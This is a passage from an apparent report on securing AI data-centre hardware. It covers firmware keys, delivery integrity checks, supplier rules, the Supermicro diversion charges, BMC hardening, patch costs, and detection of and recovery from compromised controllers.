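A buyer that holds its own firmware keys is better protected if the vendor's keys are stolen. According to an IBM white paper, the server's maker normally controls the keys that verify its firmware, and the settings at delivery determine whether anyone else can take control of them. The Open Compute Project's secure boot guidelines require devices to allow a complete transfer of control, for example by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's. OpenTitan chips let each owner do this without the chip maker's help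 or interference.

CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes an Open Compute Project specification that establishes the owner's key without burning it into fuses, so a later owner can install a different one. Caliptra's developers are still adding support for it, so buyers have to ask whether a given product includes it yet.

An owner with its own key has to guard it and sign every update. Losing the key could leave the machines unable to accept new firmware, so the specification includes recovery procedures.

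To install OpenBMC, a buyer needs a board that accepts firmware the buyer has signed, documentation of the board's sensors, fans and power controls, and a warranty that survives the change. The buyer also takes over patching from the maker. An operator running its own copy of OpenBMC would have had to deal with the authentication bypass of September 2026 itself.

Purchase contracts are mostly confidential, so the following comparison is an estimate:

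| Term | Ordinary buyer | Very large buyer |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Often partial or missing | Complete, sometimes with source code |
| Audit results | The short report, if the vendor published one | Unpublished findings too |
| Patch deadline | The vendor's standard support terms | A negotiated number of days |
| Signing keys | Whatever the vendor uses | Separate keys for its own machines |
| Buyer-held keys and OpenBMC | Only on models that already allow them | Written into the specification |

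The largest cloud companies can go further because they design many of their own boards. Google, Microsoft and AWS choose the BMC firmware and the root of trust, and order the boards from contract manufacturers. They have the design files, so they know which parts belong on the board, and they can calculate the expected firmware hashes themselves.

An operator buying finished NVL72 racks chooses the rack's builder, and perhaps the power shelves and cooling, but takes NVIDIA's GPUs and their firmware as supplied. Hyperscalers also buy NVIDIA's GPUs and depend on NVIDIA for those parts much as other buyers do.

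### Checking a delivery

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), published as NIST Special Publication 1800-34, describes NIST's model for checking hardware. The maker creates a signed record of the machine, the buyer verifies the record on delivery, and the owner repeats the check while the machine is in use. In a passage quoted by Eclypsium, NIST says integrity requires that the device is genuine and that nobody has altered it without the owner's knowledge and permission. NIST also observes that organisations typically accept deliveries without any technical check of their integrity.

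The seller can close each crate with numbered seals and send the numbers and photographs separately, so that the buyer's staff can compare them before opening anything. A broken seal is a good reason to refuse a crate, but an intact one is weak evidence that nobody has opened it. The NSA repackaged the equipment it intercepted, and an agency able to do that can probably copy a seal.

Staff then match the serial numbers with the order. Stickers alone are easy to move, so NIST's model relies on a platform certificate. This is a file, signed by the maker, that lists the server's main components and ties the list to the machine's TPM. The buyer's software does three things:

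1. It verifies the maker's signature on the certificate.
2. It asks the TPM to prove that it holds the matching secret key.
3. It takes an inventory of the parts and compares it with the list.

An empty case with a genuine sticker would fail at the second step, and a server with a substituted drive would fail at the third. A counterfeit part that reports a copied serial number could still pass, as could an added chip that reports nothing. An integrator that has legitimately added network cards must supply an updated certificate, or genuine machines will fail.

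The NSA's guide similarly asks US agencies to buy computers with suitable security features and test them before acceptance, according to SoS-VO's summary, *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management*. Limited product support is a practical difficulty. Boyens and colleagues include instructions for equipment from Dell, HPE, HP Inc., Intel and Seagate, but none for NVIDIA, so the buyer of an AI rack has to ask the rack's builder for platform certificates.

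After the inventory, the buyer compares firmware hashes with references that an intruder at the seller could not also have changed, such as those from an earlier delivery, another customer's records or a log kept outside the vendor. The measurements should come from the root of trust, because a compromised BMC may report a false version. If a hash matches no known release, the buyer should hold the machine until the maker explains it. Sometimes the explanation will be an ordinary factory version that the maker never published.

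Reflashing from a known image removes changes that the hashes miss, such as code hidden in saved settings, but only if the installed firmware has no part in the process. At half an hour each, reflashing the 71 BMCs in one GB200 rack by hand would take about 36 hours. A buyer would probably do this only for second-hand machines and those intended for the most sensitive work, and rely on the root of trust to supervise the update on the rest.

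The buyer sets new credentials after the reflash, because malicious firmware could record any password set earlier. The buyer deletes unknown BMC accounts, gives each controller its own password and replaces any test keys. The buyer can also give components a new identity. The Open Compute Project explains that Caliptra can derive a device's identity key from a factory secret and a random value that the operator adds on arrival. A thief who copied the factory secret earlier in the supply chain could not calculate the new key.

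Physical inspection comes last, on a sample of boards. Software can compare a photograph of each board with one of a reference board and mark the differences, and an X-ray can reveal parts beneath other parts or between the board's layers. Makers often substitute an equivalent component when one runs out, which causes false alarms unless the HBOM lists the alternatives. Neither method would reveal a chip that looks identical to the genuine one but contains different circuits. Both methods also depend on the reference board being clean.

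### What a sample can find

Suppose a buyer receives N boards, somebody has altered K of them, and the buyer inspects n at random. If the inspectors always recognise an altered board, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

If 10 boards in a shipment of 10,000 are altered, inspecting 200 at random gives about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of picking at least one of them. If only one board is altered, the chance is 2%.

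| Altered boards in 10,000 | Inspect 200 | Inspect 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 87% | More than 99.9% |

The buyer would need to inspect about 2,600 boards to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 altered boards, and 9,500 if only one were altered. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered boards they see, the 18% chance falls to less than 10%.

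Random inspection therefore suits mass tampering, and it works better when buyers share their results. If 10 buyers each had 10 altered boards among 10,000 and each inspected 200, the chance that at least one of them would find an altered board would be about 87%. Random inspection will almost always miss a board altered for one customer. The buyer can improve the odds by choosing which boards to inspect, starting with those from crates that arrived late and those in servers that will hold model weights.

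Software can check the firmware on every machine for little extra cost. If components report their firmware measurements accurately, checking all 10,000 boards will find altered firmware even if only one board has it. A buyer with a limited budget should therefore check the firmware of every unit before paying for any X-rays.

### Rules about suppliers

US rules mostly name companies, though some apply to whole countries:

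| Rule | What it restricts | What it means for a server buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 of a 2018 defence law | Federal purchases of telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and contracts with firms that use it | Government contractors must keep this equipment out of their own networks |
| Section 5949 of a 2022 defence law | Federal purchases, from December 2027, of electronics containing chips from the Chinese makers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT | Sellers need to know who made the memory and storage chips |
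| Entity List | Exports of American technology to listed companies, including Huawei and the server maker Inspur | Buying from them is not banned, but they may lose access to American parts |
| FCC Covered List | New approvals for equipment from listed companies | In October 2025 the US communications regulator (FCC) voted to include devices that contain their components |
| Commerce Department technology powers | Transactions with firms under the influence of "foreign adversaries", including China | The department can ban a product, as it did with Kaspersky's software in 2024 |

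The Commerce Department's powers could cover Chinese equipment in American data centres. Reuters reported in February 2026 that, before a meeting between Trump and Xi, the department had shelved a plan to restrict this equipment.

NIST's Special Publication 800-161 advises organisations to rank suppliers by how much damage they could do, put security requirements in contracts, and plan for losing a supplier, but it doesn't ban any suppliers. It assigns this work at the level of the whole organisation, its business processes and individual systems. Federal agencies have to take it into account, and private buyers can use it as a checklist.

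The EU regulates the product instead. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell digital products in the EU to report actively exploited flaws. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw is being exploited, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, so a server maker that learned today of attacks on a five-year-old BMC would have to report them.

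The rest of the act applies from December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to compile an SBOM and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They will have to show the SBOM to regulators on request but need not publish it, so a customer who wants a copy will still have to require one in the contract.

### Excluding suppliers by origin

The case for excluding a maker is that a buyer's checks work badly against it, though they work fairly well against an outsider who alters a server in transit. The maker signs the firmware, publishes the reference hashes and could write a deliberate weakness that looks like an ordinary bug. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese maker might have little choice about adding one. Avoiding such a maker is much cheaper than trying to prove that its firmware is harmless.

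Critics of exclusion point out that every server contains parts from several firms. NVIDIA's update tool for its own racks supports power shelves from Shenzhen-based Megmeet, so an American design can contain Chinese firmware. Bans on named companies also don't prevent interdiction, since the NSA's targets had bought American equipment. Moore's 2026 research lists 12 confirmed findings each for Dell and the Chinese company H3C, and gives no sign that ordinary bugs depend on a vendor's nationality.

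Huawei's conviction is only indirect support for excluding it as a supplier. In November 2026, a Brooklyn jury found the company and three affiliates guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering and obstruction of justice, and the company plans to appeal. The verdict is a reason to doubt Huawei's honesty, but none of the reported charges concerned hidden access to customers' equipment.

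An operator that fears theft by China has good reason to exclude firms that Beijing can compel, especially those that sign firmware. It has no reason to check its other suppliers less carefully, because the documented breaches of hardware vendors were at Gigabyte, MSI, ASUS and Supermicro, and the US rules above exclude none of them.

### China's questions to NVIDIA

The Chinese government has applied the same reasoning to an American supplier. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips, and a bill introduced in the US Congress that May would require advanced chips to verify their location.

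NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in "kill switch" would be a permanent flaw that criminals and hostile states could exploit. The regulator published no technical evidence. Outsiders cannot easily confirm NVIDIA's denial either, because they cannot rebuild its GPU firmware and inspect the result.

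In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built software that could show which country its chips were operating in. The customer chooses whether to install it. One of its methods measures how long a GPU takes to exchange messages with NVIDIA's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the GPU is at most 1,000 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the GPU is far away, because congestion could also cause the delay. NVIDIA said the software could not control the GPU.

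The software does not confirm China's allegation, because an optional program that reports to its owner is quite different from hidden access in a chip. It does show that a GPU can help produce evidence of its location for a remote party, and a Chinese customer might reasonably fear that a future US law would make this compulsory. Like an American buyer of Chinese equipment, that customer would then depend on updates signed by a maker it distrusts.

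### The diversion charges at Supermicro

The 2026 case against people linked to Supermicro is about where servers were sent, and nobody is accused of altering a server to spy on its owner. The charges are conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to defraud the United States (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*).

Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that, according to prosecutors, Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed them in unmarked boxes through brokers to Chinese buyers. About a fifth of the $2.5 billion in sales came within a few weeks in 2025, before new US licensing rules were due to start. Tom's Hardware's *Super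 Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Sun, the contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court set co-founder Liaw's trial for 2 November. A third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive that autumn. Supermicro said in August that an independent review had found its current senior management unaware of the scheme. The company had broken export rules before (Fortune, 2026), so a buyer may fairly ask how well it supervises its sales staff.

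The alleged deception worked because the inspections were weak. According to Scannell, one of Supermicro's compliance auditors was off-site, at entertainment the Southeast Asian company had paid for, while Sun sent photographs and videos of dummy servers. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who was checking on servers that had already left for China, according to the indictment. A platform certificate check on a few randomly chosen machines would probably have exposed the dummies, because an empty case has no TPM to answer the challenge.

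## Running, patching and recovering a cluster

Inspecting servers on delivery establishes their condition only on that day. Over the next few years, researchers will publish flaws in the firmware, customers will come and go, and technicians will replace parts. The operator has to keep intruders out while keeping the GPUs busy, and these aims often conflict.

### Which control closes which route

Moore ended his Black Hat talk with a ranked list of BMC controls, with turning off IPMI first and closing the channel from the host second. Most of the rows below come from his list, but the gateway and the tenant reset are additions.

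| Route | Control | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting password codes over IPMI | Turn off IPMI on the network and use Redfish | Flaws in Redfish |
| From the host to its own BMC | Close the in-band channel and the internal network link | ASPEED's hardware bridges, if the firmware leaves them on |
| From one BMC to the next | Let each BMC reach only a few central machines | Those central machines |
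| Reusing a stolen password | Different credentials on every device, changed regularly | Keys that the maker built into the firmware |
| An administrator's infected laptop | A monitored gateway with multi-factor login | A dishonest administrator |
| Firmware left by the previous tenant | Rewrite and check firmware between tenants | Parts that nobody can check |

On many management networks every BMC can send traffic to every other, although BMCs usually need to reach only the administrators' gateway, the log server and the provisioning system. Moore recommends a separate VLAN for each device where the network allows it. There are only 4,094 usable VLAN numbers, too few to give each of the 71,000 BMCs in 1,000 GB200 racks its own. An operator could reuse the same 71 numbers in every rack, or turn on port isolation, a switch feature that stops devices on the same VLAN from reaching one another.

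Separate switches and cables for the management network are safer than VLANs, because a wrong setting cannot join two networks that share no equipment. Where separate cabling is impractical, the operator can encrypt management traffic so that only devices with the right keys can take part. This keeps out an intruder elsewhere on the network, but not one who controls a BMC and therefore has its keys.

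There seems to be no published comparison of break-ins at clusters with and without an isolated management network. The argument for isolation is that it also protects against flaws that have no patch. runZero advises owners of the BMCs affected by its unpublished findings to limit access to trusted addresses in the meantime.

Using only Redfish removes the password-code weakness, but BMCs still need to be isolated. In Moore's scan, 84,765 devices answered over Redfish, more than twice as many as over IPMI, and one of the Redfish and web flaws he lists gives an attacker full control of a BMC without a login. The MegaRAC flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 was also in Redfish.

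Redfish also depends on certificates, which let an administrator's computer confirm that it has reached the right BMC. Moore found 24,604 devices with the vendor's default certificate and 13,669 whose private key is in published firmware. An intruder with that key and a position on the network could impersonate the BMC and collect the administrator's password.

On rented servers, the provider has to close every route from the customer's operating system to the BMC. Moore notes that bare-metal providers already disable KCS. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*, an article that promotes Eclypsium's products, the 2025 MegaRAC flaw was also reachable through Redfish's own link to the host. Disabling KCS alone would still have left BMCs exposed to customers.

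Credentials need separate attention because firmware updates do not change them. Of the 694 iLO controllers that Moore found with their factory password, 269 ran the last firmware version HPE released for iLO 4, so somebody had patched them without changing the password. Most of the 694 were blade servers, which administrators set up through a shared enclosure instead of one at a time. Changing a password may also leave other keys in place. On one Huawei BMC, Moore found a default key for SNMP, a monitoring protocol, that gives administrator rights and still works after a password reset.

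With 71,000 BMCs, software has to create and change the passwords. The database that stores them is as valuable as the provisioning system and needs the same protection.

Administrators should reach all of this through a gateway, or bastion host, that checks and records every session. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft NIST guideline for supercomputers and AI clusters, asks operators to define such a path and keep it separate from the one ordinary users take. OpenBMC's *Network Security Considerations* adds that a command line on the BMC gives operators more privilege than they need and is best left off after installation. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) recommends accepting connections only from known addresses and blocking IPMI's port on unsecured networks. The guide also offers a stronger password code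 of Supermicro's own, apparently the mode later found to allow a login bypass.

### What the official guidance requires

The NSA and CISA published joint guidance on hardening baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on 14 June 2023. CISA (2023) observed that organisations often overlook credentials, firmware updates and network separation for these controllers. Neal Ziring, the NSA's technical director, made a similar point about BMC defences in general (NSA, 2023). The guidance is voluntary.

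According to SecurityWeek, CISA and the NSA recommend changing default credentials, isolating BMCs on a VLAN, limiting connections, checking for updates and monitoring the BMC's integrity. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* adds that the VLAN should have no internet access and that owners should check for updates monthly or quarterly. Integrity monitoring relies on a root of trust where the server has one, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*.

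These recommendations are a sound minimum for a company that runs only its own workloads on its own servers, but they leave two gaps for an AI cluster. Putting all BMCs on a single VLAN still lets an intruder move from one BMC to another, and none of the recommendations covers cleaning firmware between customers.

CISA's directive 23-02, from the same week, is binding but narrower. Once CISA or a US federal civilian agency finds one of the agency's management interfaces on the internet, the agency has 14 days to take it off the internet or put separate access control in front of it. The directive covers BMCs such as iLO and iDRAC. It does not address intruders who start from inside the building or from a rented server.

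Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for installing patches. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases them on four questions: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives total or partial control. DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, reproduce all 16 combinations. A BMC flaw that gives total control would get these deadlines:

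| Flaw | BMC on the internet | BMC on a private network |
|---|---|---|
| In the catalogue, can be automated | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Not in the catalogue, can be automated | 3 days | 60 days |
| Not in the catalogue, cannot be automated | 14 days | At the next system upgrade |

Checking for intruders matters because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already there, and on an infected iLO 4 the patch might not even install. The private-network column is a poor fit for rented clusters because the directive's test for public exposure does not count tenants. Supermicro's forged-image flaws, for example, require administrator rights, so they would probably fall in the bottom row and could wait for an upgrade, even though a tenant with an open channel to the BMC has those rights from the start.

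The directive applies only to federal civilian agencies and excludes national security systems. Butera, a CISA official, told AFCEA that the agency encourages others to treat its directives as best practice. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a law firm's alert, notes that the directive does not directly bind contractors but requires agencies to review their contracts. A cloud company that hosts government systems may therefore have to meet the deadlines under a contract, while a private AI laboratory has no such duty.

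NIST's Special Publication 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering AI clusters. The final version, published in May, is for high-performance computing systems, including those that train AI models. It starts from NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and adapts 60 of those controls. Companies may use it voluntarily.

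The 2025 draft divides a system into zones for access, management, computing and storage, and only administrators may enter the management zone. Users need multi-factor authentication to log in, but may then move between machines under the same identity without repeating it. Because encryption between machines may be impractical, the draft accepts private networks instead.

The draft is of limited use against hardware attacks for three reasons. It never mentions BMCs, it carries over NIST's 12 supply-chain controls without explaining how they apply to these systems, and it suggests that scanning one of several identical machines may be enough. Scanning one machine works for finding an outdated version, but an implant on a single server would almost certainly go unnoticed. Guo and colleagues note that systems with several tenants may need their own guidance, and an operator guarding valuable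 weights could reasonably choose NIST's high baseline instead.

### Resetting servers between tenants

The NIST draft asks operators to clear a GPU's data before giving it to the next user, but does not ask for a firmware reset. Since Eclypsium's Cloudborne test found altered BMC firmware on a returned server, a provider of bare-metal machines needs a longer routine:

1. Take the server out of service and disconnect it from the customer's network.
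2. Rewrite the firmware of the BMC, UEFI, GPUs, network cards and drives from trusted images, without relying on the firmware already there.
3. Delete accounts, saved settings and logs, and create new credentials.
4. Erase the GPU memory and the local drives.
5. Request an attestation report and compare it with the reference values before the next customer gets access.

Resetting a server between customers takes up a larger share of its time when rentals are short. If the routine takes 30 minutes, a server rented for three hours at a time spends a seventh of its time being reset, compared with about 0.07% for monthly rentals. A provider of short rentals therefore has a strong incentive to skip steps, or to sell virtual machines instead, which give customers less direct access to the firmware.

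Cybersecurity News also recommends rechecking GPU and BMC firmware at each handover. No provider appears to have published test results showing that its resets remove a planted change, although any provider could repeat Eclypsium's test on its own servers.

### What patching costs

Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and a firmware update takes each server out of use for 30 minutes. The loss is

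10,000 × 8 × 0.5 = 40,000 GPU-hours

One update would use 40,000 GPU-hours, worth $100,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. That is only 0.006% of the cluster's capacity for a year, and monthly updates would use about 0.07%. A BMC can often restart while the host keeps working, so updating only the BMC may lose much less GPU time.

The sum is right for servers that work independently, such as those answering users' requests. It can be far too low for a training run, because all the machines have to wait if some are missing. If the whole cluster works on one run, the order of the updates matters more than their length:

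| How the operator updates | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|
| Independent servers, in any order | 40,000 |
| One training run, all servers at once | 40,000 |
| One training run, 20 groups in turn, with the run stopped each time | 800,000 |
| One training run, 20 groups in turn, with spare servers and 10 minutes lost per swap | About 267,000, plus the cost of the spares |

Updating everything at once disrupts a training run least, but it is also the most dangerous approach if the update is faulty. A power cut halfway through, a bug, or an unexpected combination of parts, as with the GB300's memory modules, can leave a server unable to start.

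Operators limit this risk with a staged rollout. If a faulty update disables one server in 100, a trial on 10 servers has a 10% chance of revealing the fault, a trial on 100 has a 63% chance, and a trial on 300 has a 95% chance. The 300-server trial would disable about three servers instead of the 100 that a full rollout would. If each repair takes two days, losing 100 servers would take away another 38,400 GPU-hours, almost doubling the GPU-hours lost to the update.

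Administrators usually have to try an update on working machines because, as Guo and colleagues point out in the draft, a test system of the same scale or with the same special hardware is often impractical. They add that administrators can run rolling upgrades through the cluster's job scheduler, which places the update between jobs.

An operator may be unable to return to the previous firmware version after an update, so it needs to find problems during the trial. Cybersecurity News reports that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for one family of NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards could make a GPU disappear during start-up, and that NVIDIA recommends 1.7.0. For the boards' secure mode, owners who have installed 1.8.0 cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

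Operators have other reasons to delay patching. According to Guo and colleagues, some jobs run longer than the organisation's patch deadline, and fixes depend on vendors' schedules. Responsibility is often unclear. In SC Media, Justin Beals of Strike Graph said that BMCs almost never appear in an ordinary vulnerability scan or inventory, and Kevin Surace of TokenCore said that many organisations set them up once and then forget them.

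Deadlines alone have not ensured that known flaws get fixed. Verizon's 2026 data breach report, cited by Tenable, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. These figures cover all types of flaw, and no separate figure for firmware is available. CISA's original directive on the catalogue did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

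On these figures, patching is still worth the downtime. Losing all 10,000 servers for one day would waste 1.92 million GPU-hours, the same as 48 updates. Monthly patching of independent servers would therefore save as many GPU-hours as it uses if it prevented one such day every four years, before counting any stolen data. The case is weaker for a training run that has to stop 20 times, so it makes sense to save routine updates for a planned pause and interrupt the run only for flaws that attackers are already using.

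### Detecting a compromised controller

SecurityWeek reports the NSA and CISA's warning that an intruder on a BMC could switch off the TPM or spread implants without being noticed by ordinary endpoint tools, network intrusion detection or TPM attestation. An operator therefore has to collect evidence elsewhere:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sending BMC logs to another machine | New accounts, logins, updates, unexplained restarts | Attacks that create no log entry; anything after the intruder controls the logging |
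| Watching management traffic at the switch | One BMC contacting another; connections to the internet; large transfers | Traffic through the host's network card or a radio; an implant that stays silent |
| Periodic attestation | Changed firmware on parts that can report | Code only in working memory; saved settings; a broken root of trust |
| Reading the flash chip by another route | Changed firmware and settings, even if the BMC lies | Code only in working memory; added chips; parts with no reference image |

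BMC logs are most useful for the period before an intruder takes over the BMC. The intruder cannot delete entries already sent to another machine, and a BMC that suddenly stops sending them is worth inspecting in person. But the logs do not record offline password guessing or access through ASPEED's bridges.

NVIDIA recommends treating BMC events as security logs and watching for changes in firmware, settings and login behaviour. The draft NIST guidance gives the management zone the highest priority for logging and the computing zone the lowest. This is a sensible way to save storage if the operator counts the BMCs as part of the management zone, even though they sit inside the computing servers.

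Management traffic is easier to monitor than other cluster traffic because the operator knows which machines should communicate. If BMC-to-BMC traffic is blocked, even one attempt at it is a warning sign. The operator should record traffic at the switch, because a compromised BMC can misreport its own connections.

Reading the flash chip gives the strongest evidence of the four, if the BMC is not involved in the reading. A root-of-trust chip next to the flash can do it automatically. Without one, a technician has to power down the server and attach a reader. If each server takes half an hour, six or seven technicians could read 100 a day. They would need 100 days to check 10,000 servers, and would take 50 days on average to reach an implant. An operator without root-of-trust chips would do better to read manually only the servers that another method has flagged and a small random sample.

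There is no public data on how often these methods succeed. The best-documented BMC implant, iLOBleed, was discovered because of the damage it did, not through routine monitoring.

### Recovering a compromised server

The order of the steps matters, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence or give the intruder the new passwords.

1. **Isolate the server.** The operator disconnects it at the switches, on both the management network and the main one, since a command sent through the BMC may not take effect. Cutting the power would erase the BMC's working memory, so it is better to leave the power on unless the implant is doing damage. Other servers that the BMC could reach, or that had the same password, are also suspects.

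2. **Preserve the evidence.** The operator saves the central logs and traffic records, then shuts down the server and copies the flash chips with an external reader. The copy allows investigators to look for the same implant on other machines, and reflashing without one would lose that chance. If many servers are affected, keeping a few of them untouched costs little.

3. **Reflash from outside.** A technician rewrites the chips with an external programmer, or a recovery chip restores a protected copy. The UEFI and BMC firmware need rewriting in the same session, because either may be able to reinfect the other, and any spare copy of the firmware on the board needs it too. Settings have to be entered afresh, since a saved backup could contain the intruder's code.

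4. **Replace what nobody can verify.** This includes parts without a trusted image or a way to read their contents, and processors whose permanent secrets may have leaked. Replacing a whole GB200 compute tray may be cheaper than clearing each of its firmware entries. The replacement needs the same checks as a new delivery.

5. **Change every secret the machine held.** The list includes BMC passwords and certificates, SSH keys, storage credentials, access to the provisioning system and any keys that decrypt model weights. Passwords that also work on other machines need changing immediately, from a computer known to be clean. Those for the affected server should wait until after the reflash.

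6. **Decide about the weights and checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training.

If the intruder could read the model weights, the operator has to assume that a copy exists, and repairing or replacing the server will not get it back. Traffic records may show that no transfer large enough to contain the weights took place, but only if the operator was monitoring every route out of the cluster.

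The operator also needs to know whether someone altered the model. For finished weights, the operator can compare the file's hash with one recorded earlier on a separate machine. This does not work for a checkpoint that the compromised server helped to produce, because the recorded hash would match the altered version. The cautious choice is to retrain from the last checkpoint saved before the earliest possible intrusion.

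If the last trusted checkpoint is 10 days old, repeating the training since then on 80,000 GPUs takes 19.2 million GPU-hours, as much as 480 of the firmware updates described above. Off-device logs can reduce the amount of training to repeat by showing when the intrusion began. An operator might also rerun a short stretch of the training on clean machines and compare the results. But training on many GPUs seldom gives identical numbers, so a small deliberate change could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

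NIST's draft is of limited help on backups. Guo and colleagues observe that full backups may be too expensive and that intermediate results often "have little innate value", which is true of many scientific simulations. But an AI developer's checkpoints are also intermediate results, and each one may represent millions of GPU-hours. The draft gives priority to backing up critical project data. A developer should treat checkpoints as critical data and keep some copies in storage that the training servers cannot overwrite.

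No operator has published an account of recovering an AI cluster from a firmware implant. The sequence above is based on how the hardware works and on the failures of iLOBleed's victims and IBM's early resets. An operator can test most of it in advance by planting a harmless change on one server and asking staff to find and remove it.
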